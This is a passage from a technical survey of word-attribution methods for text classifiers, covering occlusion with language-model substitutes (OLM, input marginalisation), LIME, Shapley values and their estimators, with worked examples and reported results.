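Both scores fall as m_i rises, so if they use the same m_i, they rank the words of a text in the same order. Their sizes can be very different when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If f(x) is 0.999 and m_i is 0.98, the OLM score is 0.019, but the difference in log-odds is 3.0. Kim and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which makes their published scores 1.44 times as large as they would be with natural logarithms.

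Running the classifier on BERT's whole vocabulary for every word would be very slow. Harbecke and Alt sample 100 candidates per word according to their probabilities. Kim and colleagues instead keep every candidate with a probability above 0.00001 and rescale the remaining probabilities. This left 791 candidates per word on average, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the whole vocabulary. Even a threshold of 0.001, which left only 33 candidates, gave a correlation of 0.9928. Truncation gives the same score every time, whereas sampled scores vary somewhat between runs.

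### "Bad" and its alternatives

Suppose that a language model proposes three words for the gap in "not … overall", and that the classifier gives these outputs:

| Word in the gap | Language model's probability | Log-odds for "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.6 | +2 | 0.881 |
| good | 0.3 | −2 | 0.119 |
| great | 0.1 | −1 | 0.269 |

The average is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.591, which is 0.37 in log-odds. Input marginalisation therefore gives "bad" a score of 2 − 0.37 = 1.63, and OLM gives it 0.881 − 0.591 = 0.29. The input marginalisation score is lower than the leave-one-out score of +3 mainly because the original output has 60% of the weight in the average.

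Suppose the classifier and the text stay the same, but a different language model gives "bad" a probability of 0.98 and "good" 0.02. The average rises to 0.866, and the score falls to 0.14 in log-odds and 0.015 in probability.

A rearrangement of the OLM formula makes the reason clear. If q is the language model's probability for the original word, then

OLM score = (1 − q) × (f(x) − average output for the other candidates)

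With the first language model this is 0.4 × 0.724 = 0.29, and with the second it is 0.02 × 0.762 = 0.015. The second factor, which measures how much the classifier's output depends on having "bad" there rather than another candidate, hardly changes, so nearly all of the fall comes from 1 − q, which depends only on the language model.

### Words that deletion undervalues

Harbecke and Alt illustrate OLM with a film review that reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." A RoBERTa-based classifier correctly labelled it negative. Deleting "forced" made little difference, presumably because "condescending" is enough for a negative label. But when "forced" was replaced with words generated by BERT, the probability of "negative" fell to 0.0007 for "warm" and 0.0008 for "nice", while it stayed close to 1 for "cold" and "old".

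Harbecke and Alt list the substitutes that BERT proposed more than once, which account for 43 of the 100 draws. The label changed to positive in 19 of these draws. The average probability of "negative" across the 43 is 0.55, so "forced" would score about 0.45 based on these draws alone. Deleting "forced" only removes its negative evidence, and the rest of the sentence compensates for the loss. A substitute such as "warm" adds positive evidence that conflicts with the rest, and the classifier gives the opening word enough weight to override "condescending".

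Comparing a word with its possible replacements can produce scores that look wrong at first. Harbecke's (2021) master's thesis, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, which extends the work on OLM, discusses the review "good film, but very glum." The classifier gave it a 98% probability of being positive. Deletion attributed almost all of this to "good", but OLM also gave "glum" a positive score. This was because BERT produced "bad" as the replacement in 26 of 100 draws, and "good film, but very bad" had only a 0.3% probability of being positive. "Glum" therefore supports the positive label only in comparison with the words that could have replaced it.

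Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with the word "bit" in negative reviews, where it softened "disappointing". A writer could have put "very" there instead, so "bit" counts against the negative label. Input marginalisation gave "bit" a negative score for that label, but replacing the word with the padding token did not.

Harbecke and Alt also propose a second measure, OLM-S, which is the standard deviation of the classifier's output over the candidates:

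OLM-S_i = √( Σ_w p(w | rest of the text) × (f(text with w in position i) − m_i)² )

OLM-S is 0.36 for the gap in "not … overall" with the first language model. It does not depend on which word the writer chose, so "not good overall" and "not bad overall" have the same OLM-S at that position, although the OLM score is −0.47 for "good" and +0.29 for "bad". OLM-S therefore describes the position rather than the word, but it can usefully supplement a word's score. If a word has an OLM score near zero and a large OLM-S, the classifier is sensitive to that position, and the word there gives an output close to the average.

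### Scores for several labels

Harbecke and Alt propose that a word's scores for all the labels should sum to zero, which they call the class zero-sum axiom. The label probabilities always sum to one, so a word can make one label more likely only by making others less likely. A method that gave "superb" a score above zero for both the "positive" and "negative" labels would not help explain the classifier.

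OLM satisfies the axiom because the original probabilities and the averages each sum to one over the labels, so their differences sum to zero. For example, "bad" scores +0.29 for "positive" and −0.29 for "negative". Input marginalisation also satisfies it with two labels, because the log-odds of one are the negative of the log-odds of the other. With three labels it generally does not. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the original text and average 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 over the candidates, the scores are +1.79, −1.35 and −1.35, which sum to −0.91.

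No method can satisfy both the zero-sum axiom and completeness, another common requirement, under which the scores of all the words for a label must sum to the model's output for that label. The outputs for all the labels sum to 1, so under completeness the scores of every word for every label must also sum to 1. Under the zero-sum axiom, the same scores must sum to 0.

Harbecke prefers the zero-sum axiom, arguing that completeness forces a method to distribute credit even when a text contains no evidence for any label. However, the two axioms do not conflict if the classifier's outputs sum to zero over the labels, as Harbecke notes. They are also compatible under a weaker version of completeness, in which the scores need only sum to the difference between the output on the text and the output on some reference input, because these differences sum to zero over all labels. Shapley values and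 integrated gradients use the weaker version, so the proof does not count against them.

### Several words at once

Replacing one word at a time cannot reveal everything about "good film, but very glum", since the words around the gap already limit what can go in it. To score two words together, Kim and colleagues use the chain rule of probability to work out how likely each pair of substitutes is. If v and w are candidates for two hidden positions, then

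p(v and w | rest) = p(v | rest) × p(w | rest, v)

The researcher hides both positions and gets BERT's probabilities for v. They then insert each v in turn, get BERT's probabilities for w in the remaining gap, and run the classifier on the text with each pair filled in.

The computation needed grows quickly with the number of hidden words. With 791 candidates in each position, there are about 626,000 combinations for two words and about 495 million for three. Random sampling needs much less computation, because each draw takes only one run of the language model per hidden word and one run of the classifier, but it does not solve the problem of quality. Harbecke expects the language model's errors to accumulate as more words are missing, which fits the poor results Hase and colleagues got when they used marginalisation on a large part of a text.

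### The original evidence

Harbecke and Alt compared OLM's scores with those of other methods but did not try to show that OLM is more faithful. They argued for it on theoretical grounds because they believe that no general test of explanations exists. Kim and colleagues reported tests, all on film reviews from SST-2, and input marginalisation did best in each.

In the main test, they replaced a review's highest-scored words one by one with words drawn from BERT's predictions, up to 20% of the text. They plotted the classifier's probability for its original label and measured the area under the curve. A small area means the probability fell quickly, so the scores had picked out words that mattered. Over 700 sentences, the average area was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.528 for the padding token and 0.517 for the unknown-word token. The differences are small, and they did not test deleting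 words as a comparison. Pham and colleagues also argue that the test favours input marginalisation because both use BERT to replace words.

SST-2 includes human sentiment tags for single words, which Kim and colleagues used in two further comparisons. In one, they measured the share of positive-tagged words that ranked among the ten highest-scored words in 100 sentences. The share was 0.72 for input marginalisation and 0.64 for the padding token. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the sentences average only about 20 tokens, so ten words picked at random would include roughly half of the tagged ones.

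The last comparison produced the largest difference. Over 500 sentences, words tagged as neutral had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher figure to unfamiliar inputs, which may well be part of the explanation, but many neutral words are also easy to predict. In Harbecke's example, BERT restored the comma in 84 of 100 draws and the full stop in all 100. For such predictable words, the factor 1 − q makes the OLM score small whether or not the classifier uses the word, and it also reduces the log-odds score. Input marginalisation would therefore give neutral words low scores even if the padding token caused no problems.

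### The language model's share in the score

Kim and colleagues changed the language model while keeping the classifier fixed, much as in the "not bad overall" example. With ordinary BERT, the words "film" and "movie" in a positive review scored 0.256 and 0.631. After two rounds of further training on SST-2, BERT became better at predicting words in film reviews, and the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. Kim and colleagues regard the new scores as more accurate, since "film" and "movie" express no sentiment. But the scores probably fell because a language model trained on film reviews can easily predict these words. If so, the fall is weak evidence about how the classifier treats them.

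Without such training, BERT's replacements can be odd. It most often replaced "film" in "good film, but very glum" with "looking", and it also used "news", "idea" and "question". Several of these turned the label negative, so the method gave "film" some of the credit for the positive label. BERT most often replaced "forced" with "familiar", which makes the review begin "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Texts like these are grammatical or nearly so, but nobody would write them as film reviews, so the method only reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

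Harbecke found a more systematic distortion in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. BERT learned from text that is mostly well formed, so the words it proposes tend to make a sentence acceptable, whether or not it was before. "John paid me against the book" is unacceptable, but replacing "paid" with BERT's proposals "pushed" or "pressed" makes it acceptable, so "paid" gets a large score. Among the sentences that the classifier labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9, the average word scored 0.275 in the 165 unacceptable ones and 0.038 in the 678 acceptable ones. Deletion had the opposite tendency, because removing a word is more likely to break a good sentence than to repair a bad one. With both methods, much of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable sentences comes from how the method alters them.

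### Predictable words

Pham and colleagues object to input marginalisation mainly because its scores depend on the language model. If the language model gives the original word a probability close to 1, the average is almost the same as the original output, and the word scores close to zero however strongly the classifier relies on it.

One example is a pair of sentences from e-SNLI, "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and "A group of people prepare cars for racing". The correct label is "contradiction", and the balloons are an obvious reason for it. When one word is missing, BERT restores "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.988 and "balloons" with 0.963. Because each word is nearly certain given the other two, marginalisation gives all three scores near zero.

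Words that can be guessed from their context are common. Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time and checked whether BERT's top suggestion was the original. It matched in 49% of cases on SST film reviews, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, where the passages are long and contain more clues. Among words that human annotators had marked as important, the figures were 41%, 43% and 69%. When the top suggestion was correct, BERT gave it an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86.

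From this, Pham and colleagues derive an upper limit of about 0.19 for a typical score of such a word. The limit is exact for OLM, where a score cannot exceed 1 − q, but too low for input marginalisation, which uses log-odds. If a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.999 with the original word and zero with any other, and BERT predicts the original word with a probability of 0.81, the score can be as high as 5.5. For a word as predictable as "hot", the maximum is 0.26. The objection therefore applies to all predictable words in OLM, but mainly to almost certain ones in input marginalisation.

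To test how much the scores depend on the classifier, Pham and colleagues used a check that other researchers had developed for image models. They replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers and computed the scores again. This destroys what that layer has learned, so scores that describe the classifier should change a lot.

| | Deletion | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|
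| SST-2: words whose score changes sign (%) | 71.41 | 62.27 |
| e-SNLI: words whose score changes sign (%) | 56.07 | 49.57 |
| SST-2: average change in score | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| e-SNLI: average change in score | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that input marginalisation is less sensitive to the classifier than deletion is. The changes of sign are weak evidence for this. Input marginalisation scores changed sign for at least 50% of the words on both datasets, and two unrelated sets of scores, each half positive and half negative, would differ in sign for 50%. The size of the changes is more informative, but input marginalisation scores on SST were smaller to begin with, with an average absolute value of 0.17 against 0.22 for deletion. Relative to these averages, the two methods' scores changed by similar amounts on SST-2. On e-SNLI, where both averaged 0.15, deletion scores clearly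 changed more.

The method that Pham and colleagues tested also differs from the original in averaging over only BERT's ten most likely words, to save time. On SST-2 the resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of the full method, so the full method might have given different results. None of this affects the "hot air balloons" example, where the scores stayed near zero through three randomisations, because the formula guarantees that result for any classifier.

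One repair is to leave the original word out of the average. The first language model then gives "good" a weight of 0.75 and "great" 0.25 in "not … overall", and "bad" scores 3.68. With the second model, only "good" remains and "bad" scores 4.00, so the score no longer collapses when "bad" becomes predictable. Pham and colleagues reject this idea because the remaining candidates would be so improbable that the text would become unnatural again. They are right about "hot", where BERT's next suggestion gives "compressed air balloons". But "not good overall" is a normal phrase even if its probability in that context is only 2%, so the repair could work for words that are predictable but have sensible alternatives.

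### What a word adds and what a classifier uses

Harbecke's thesis defends low scores for predictable words on the grounds that the score measures the information a word adds to its context, and a predictable word adds almost none. Anyone who reads "prepare … air balloons for takeoff" knows the missing word is "hot", so seeing it tells them nothing new. On this view, zero is the correct score for "hot", whichever classifier is used.

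The defence is sound if the aim is to measure what a word adds to its context, but not if the aim is to find out whether the classifier uses the word. BERT can infer "hot" from "air balloons", but the classifier might respond only to "hot" and ignore the other two words. "Hot" would then provide all the information that this classifier has about balloons, and still score near zero.

The difference matters in an audit. Suppose an employer wants to know whether gender influences a classifier of job references, and the classifier responds to "her" but not to "she". In "She finished her degree early", BERT can easily predict "her" from the other words, so input marginalisation would give "her" a low score. Deleting the word would show that the classifier responds to it.

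Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, illustrates this disagreement with a model that adds two numbers, each 0 or 1, which are always equal in the data. Suppose both are 1, so the output is 2. If we hide one number and infer it from the other, we always restore a 1. The output stays at 2, and both numbers score 0, even though they are the model's only inputs. If we instead draw the hidden number at random from the data, ignoring the other, it is 0 half the time. The average output is then 1.5, and each number scores 0.5.

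The two approaches get their usual names from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). A score is "true to the data" if the substitutes fit the context, and "true to the model" if they are drawn without regard to it. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that the true-to-the-model approach credits only features the model uses and ignores correlations between them. The 2020 paper argues that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. OLM and input marginalisation are true to the data. Someone who wants to know what a classifier relies on has reason to prefer the true-to-the-model approach, although it produces stranger texts.

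Unnatural substitutes may do less harm than the case for natural ones implies. Lu compared words taken at random from other texts with a language model's suggestions on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, using Shapley values, which involve replacing many words at once. With BERT, the random words gave better results on SST-2, SNLI and Yelp reviews, according to three common tests of faithfulness. Training the language model further on each task's texts improved its results considerably. The tests replaced words with padding tokens or deleted them, so they also used unnatural texts, which may have favoured the random words.

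Lu's explanation is that a substitute word adds evidence of its own. In the review "plot is fun but confusing", which BERT labelled negative, a language model might replace "plot" with "practice" and "confusing" with "brief". "Practice is fun but brief" had a 51% probability of being negative, against 3% for "plot is fun but brief". Comparing the two makes "plot" look like evidence for a positive review, mainly because "practice" is stronger evidence for a negative one.

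Lu proposes to reduce this effect by multiplying the classifier's output by a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower the more strongly the substitute by itself indicates a label. This improved the test results, but the weights do not sum to one, so the result is no longer an average. For example, if the output is 0.9 both before and after the replacement and the weight is 0.5, the word gets an importance score of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, even though the replacement did not change the output.

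### Substitutes from large language models

Newer methods also use language models to write substitutes, but often choose them by something other than likelihood. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) explains chatbot answers, and one of its variants prompts GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for replacements that fit the sentence's grammar but have as little meaning as possible. In "not bad overall", for example, "long" might replace "bad". This avoids both the predictable original and strong alternatives such as "great". The score then depends on which words GPT-4o mini supplies as neutral, and some words, such as "not", have no obvious neutral substitute.

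Another approach is to request a substitute that changes the label. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to fill the gaps in a review so that its overall sentiment becomes positive, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The substitute's probability doesn't matter here, since replacing "bad" with "good" in "not bad overall" reverses the label whether the probability of "good" in the gap is 0.3 or 0.02. But a reversal may reveal more about the position than about the original word, since a strongly emotional word can also replace a neutral one.

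Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace each token with its nearest neighbours, the tokens whose vectors are most similar to its own. Their method is for chatbots that users can reach only through a company's servers. Such a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single comparison proves little. They therefore collect several answers to the original prompt and to each altered one, convert them into vectors, and test whether the two groups differ by more than chance. In one example, the answer to a legal question depends on the name of the person involved, which should be irrelevant. A name that the rest of the prompt makes predictable could still score highly, because the neighbours do not depend on the context. The score has no sign. It measures sensitivity to small changes in meaning, so an important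 word could score low if its neighbours have nearly the same effect.

Fixed replacements remain common. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and describes token replacement as standard for text. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, compares six ways of removing part of an input but leaves out methods that fill the gap with generated content, because their behaviour depends on the model that generates it.

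## Sharing credit over many deletions

Leave-one-out and marginalisation both change one word and keep the rest of the text, so leave-one-out gives redundant words too little credit and counts the effect of a combination of words more than once. LIME and Shapley values instead run the classifier on many partial versions of a text and condense the results into one score per word. These scores are additive, meaning that the scores of the words present, plus a constant, should come close to the classifier's output.

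### LIME: a linear model of nearby texts

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It describes the classifier only in the neighbourhood of one text, and it needs nothing from the classifier except outputs. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the default code for text did as of October 2020:

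1. Choose at random how many of the text's distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, and then choose which ones. Every copy of a chosen word goes, so a review that uses "good" ten times loses all ten. Repeat this to make 5,000 partial texts.
2. Run the classifier on each partial text and record the probability of the label.
3. Give each partial text a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
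4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

If a text has d distinct words and s of them are missing, the weight is

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls. At the default of 0.25, a partial version of a 20-word text has a weight of 0.99 with one word missing, 0.50 with ten missing and 0.02 with eighteen missing. The linear model then minimises

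Σ_j weight_j × (output_j − b_0 − Σ_i b_i z_ij)²

where z_ij is 1 if partial text j contains word i and 0 if it does not. The code adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which makes little difference with 5,000 samples. Readers usually see only the few largest scores. Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of words with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the model again with those words alone.

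In one of their examples, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right 94% of the time on new posts. But LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### What the linear fit misses

The classifier ignores "overall" in "not bad overall", so its log-odds depend only on which of "not" and "bad" are present. An unweighted linear fit to the log-odds of the four subsets of these two words has a constant of −1.5 and coefficients of 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

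| Words present | Classifier's log-odds | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| not | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| bad | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| not bad | +2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The fit has the smallest total squared error of any linear model, but it still misses every output by 1.5. "Not" and "bad" together add 6 to the sum of their separate effects, and a linear model has no term for that interaction. This is a general concern with BERT, because Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that common transformers cannot represent additive functions of their tokens.

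The weights change the scores greatly. Suppose each of the four texts enters the fit once, with LIME's default weights: 1 for the full phrase, 0.50 for either word alone and 0.0003 for the empty text. The empty text hardly counts, so the fit passes almost exactly through the other three outputs. "Not" scores 4.99 and "bad" scores 2.99, nearly the same as with leave-one-out. Depending on the bandwidth, "bad" can score 0 or 3 with the same classifier and the same four outputs. Actual LIME also samples some subsets more often than others, which shifts the result again.

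Mardaoui and Garreau found a real case in which changing the bandwidth changed even the sign of a word's score. The word "came" in one document counted against the label with a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it with any bandwidth above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. They also proved that LIME gives sensible scores for simple models. If the classifier is linear, for example, a word's score is approximately its true coefficient multiplied by the value that represents the word in the text.

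### Shapley values

In 1953 the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earn it jointly. For a text, the players are the words, and the payoff v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present. The Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The formula looks complicated, but there is an equivalent procedure. Start with an empty text, add the words one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.

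"Not bad overall" has six orders. In three of them "not" arrives before "bad", so "not" changes the log-odds by −1 and "bad" then changes them by +3. In the other three "bad" arrives first and contributes −3, after which "not" contributes +5. "Overall" never changes anything. The Shapley values are therefore

- not: (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2
- bad: (−3 + 3) / 2 = 0
- overall: 0

They sum to 2, which is the difference between the full text (+2) and the empty text (0). They also equal the coefficients of the unweighted linear fit. The two calculations always agree when only two words interact, but they can differ with three or more.

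Both words score zero, but for different reasons, which can't be determined from the scores alone. "Overall" has no effect on the classifier's output, whereas "bad" has large positive effects in some orders and large negative effects in others, which cancel out.

For the redundant words "great" and "superb", the result is more intuitive than with leave-one-out. "Great" raises the log-odds by 3 when added first and by 0.2 when added after "superb", so it scores (3 + 0.2) / 2 = 1.6. "Superb" also scores 1.6, and the two scores sum to the full 3.2. In a long review, however, if ten interchangeable words express the same point, each receives only a tenth of the credit, and a single word about something less important can rank above all ten.

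Four properties, or axioms, single out Shapley values, because no other way of dividing v satisfies them all:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(all words) − v(no words).
- Symmetry: two words that have the same effect on every set of other words get the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never changes v scores 0.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two other payoffs, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

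Leave-one-out fails the first of these axioms. Satisfying all four does not make Shapley values correct in any wider sense. A reader who wants to know what happens if "bad" is deleted from this text needs the leave-one-out score of +3, and the Shapley value of 0 would mislead them.

### Fewer calls to the classifier

An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^n subsets, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample or restrict which subsets count.

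KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a weighted linear fit like LIME's but with different weights. For a subset S of n words the weight is

weight(S) = (n − 1) / (number of subsets of size |S| × |S| × (n − |S|))

The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the fit must match the output for both exactly. With this weighting, the coefficients are the Shapley values. For "not bad", the fit must give 0 for the empty text and 2 for the phrase. The coefficients are again 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad", and the fit is off by 3 for each single word.

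In practice, KernelSHAP samples subsets with probability proportional to these weights. For a 20-word text, it draws subsets of one word about five times as often as subsets of ten. LIME gives almost no weight to nearly empty texts, whereas KernelSHAP weights them as heavily as nearly complete ones. The objection that classifiers behave arbitrarily on fragments therefore applies more strongly to KernelSHAP.

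Permutation sampling, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko used in 2010, follows the definition more directly. The program draws random orders, adds the words one at a time in each, and averages the change in the model's output when each word is added. One order takes about n model calls and gives a contribution for every word. The contributions within each order sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty texts, so the estimated scores do too, however few orders are drawn.

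*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of subsets by assuming that distant words hardly interact. L-Shapley (L for "local") computes a word's Shapley value within a window of k words on either side and omits all words outside it. C-Shapley (C for "connected") considers only unbroken runs of words inside the window. The paper's example is "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." To score "not", L-Shapley with a wide enough window runs the classifier on fragments such as "It not heartwarming". C-Shapley skips these, on the assumption that "not" has about the same effect there as in "not heartwarming".

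For a run U of |U| words, C-Shapley's formula multiplies the effect of adding the word by 2 / ((|U| + 2)(|U| + 1)|U|). These factors are correct only when the text continues on both sides of the run, so runs at the edge of a text need different ones. For example, applying the printed formula to "not bad overall", with a window that covers the whole text, gives "not" a score of 0.25 instead of 2.

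| Method | Calls for n words | Calls for 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^n | 1,048,576 |
| LIME | Chosen by the user | 5,000 by default |
| KernelSHAP | Chosen by the user | Typically 25 to 2,000 |
| Permutation sampling, m orders | About m × n | About 500 for 25 orders |
| L-Shapley | 4^k × n | 80 for k = 1 |
| C-Shapley | On the order of k² × n | 74 for all runs of up to four words |

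These figures assume one call per subset. If the absent words come from random draws, each subset needs several calls.

Chen and colleagues proved that both shortcuts come close to the true Shapley values when a word is nearly independent of the words outside its window, given those inside. They then compared the methods on three older neural networks, allowing each method 4n calls, and measured how far the log-odds fell when padding replaced the top-scored words. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both shortcuts beat the alternatives on news articles. On questions and answers from Yahoo, C-Shapley did best by a wide margin, LIME came second and L-Shapley did poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the Yahoo network used phrases too long for L-Shapley's three-word window.

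With a budget of 4n calls, permutation sampling can try only four orders, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is best when computing time is plentiful. The independence assumption is also doubtful for BERT, which connects every word to every other. In "I would not, whatever the posters say, call this film good", a short window around "good" misses the negation.

### What stands in for an absent word

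All these methods also need a removal rule to compute v(S). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, list five methods that all explain a model's prediction with Shapley values and differ only in this rule. The main options are:

- Fixed baseline: the same filler, such as a padding token, takes the place of every absent word.
- Independent draws, the "true to the model" approach: the absent words come from texts picked at random.
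- Conditional draws, the "true to the data" approach: the absent words come from texts that contain the words present. In practice a language model has to supply them.

Sarpong and Commey note that independent and conditional draws agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. Lundberg and Lee's original theory used conditional draws, but KernelSHAP approximated them with independent draws, which are much easier to compute. This started a dispute over which kind of draw was the mistake.

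Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the theory was wrong. They regard a model as a device whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of an input, we should set it by hand and leave the others distributed as usual. Conditional draws also change the other inputs to match the one we have set, so the score includes the effects of those changes.

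Their example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which outputs the first and ignores the second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the inputs share a credit of 0.5. Independent draws assign all of it to the first input, while conditional draws assign 0.25 to each, since either input reveals the other.

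Something similar would happen with "hot air balloons" if the three words always occurred together and a classifier used only "hot". Input marginalisation would give "hot" a score near zero. Conditional Shapley values would give it a higher score, because it gets credit in the orders where it is added first. But "air" and "balloons" would get the same score as "hot", even though the classifier doesn't use them.

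Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, where they could calculate the correct scores, and independent draws came closer to those scores. This is weak support, because the scores they define as correct are exactly those that independent draws give for a linear model.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, defend the fixed baseline. They argue that citing Shapley's theorem in support of one particular method claims too much, because the axioms guarantee a unique answer for a given v but not for a given model. Starting from the model itself, they then prove that, apart from technicalities, Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only scores that satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not affect its score. The second is that if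 the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score must not fall either.

Sundararajan and Najmi also show how conditional draws fail when data are sparse. If no two patients in a dataset share any exact measurement, the first measurement added identifies the patient and gets all the credit, so on average every measurement gets the same score. They tested this on records of 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that used three of ten features. Conditional draws gave credit to the seven unused features, and adding a tiny amount of noise would have made all ten scores identical. Texts are even sparser, since three or four words often identify a single review in a large collection. A language model avoids the problem by generalising from similar texts, but its errors then affect the scores.

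The weakness of a fixed baseline is that somebody has to choose it. Sundararajan and Najmi see this choice as an advantage in loan decisions, where giving the baseline the applicant's own age keeps age out of an explanation meant to help the applicant qualify. They accept that in other cases no baseline stands out, and suggest averaging over several drawn from the data.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional draws on the grounds that the other approaches splice together inputs that never occur, where training has placed no limits on the model's behaviour. They generated items with 20 numbers each. In normal items all 20 roughly agreed, and in outliers the first five took the opposite value. A detector learned to separate the two perfectly. With independent draws, the five deviant numbers failed to get the five highest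 scores in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two-thirds when there was more. Conditional draws made far fewer errors. Independent draws did worse because splicing broke the agreement between the numbers and so created new outliers.

In their other main experiment, on hidden bias, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then adjusted it to stop depending on the sex column. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, presumably by getting much the same information from other columns. Independent draws gave sex an overall importance of zero in the adjusted network, while conditional draws gave similar explanations for the two networks.

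In their longer paper, Covert and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that conditional draws are the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The payoff v(S) is then the output that someone who has seen only the words in S should expect from the classifier.

The census result is less decisive than it looks. A zero for sex correctly indicates that changing that column would not change the prediction, which an engineer needs to know when deciding which inputs to remove. But it is dangerously misleading if read as proof that the network treats men and women alike. Conditional draws would flag the problem, but they would also flag any column that correlates with sex, whether or not the network uses it, so they could not show where the problem lies. An auditor therefore has reason to compute both scores.

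None of these experiments used text. In text, drawing replacement words independently produces incoherent sentences, and studies of BERT commonly use a fixed baseline of padding tokens instead. Whichever filler is used, a Shapley value averages over sets of every size, so about half the words are absent on average. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of removal rule made a large difference to BERT's accuracy in this range.

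### How much the scores vary between runs

Estimates from random samples change with the random seed. Yang, Yin and colleagues measured this effect in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), using two BERT classifiers, one for Yelp reviews and one for MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They scored 500 texts from each dataset five times with different seeds and compared the resulting token rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

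| Method | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: tokens shared in top five | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 20.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 89.5 |
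| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 128.1 |

With 200 samples, a common setting, two KernelSHAP runs on the same Yelp review agree on only about one of the five most important tokens. A user who runs it once would not notice this. With 25 samples the rankings are practically random, as expected, since a linear fit for a 100-token review then has far fewer equations than unknowns.

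Permutation sampling looks much more stable than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but it takes about 50 times as long. Its advantage is smaller when the running times are closer. With 8,000 samples, KernelSHAP has a lower rank correlation than permutation sampling on Yelp, but more of its top five tokens stay the same between runs. On MNLI, it does slightly better on both measures in less time. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a method could return the same wrong ranking every time.

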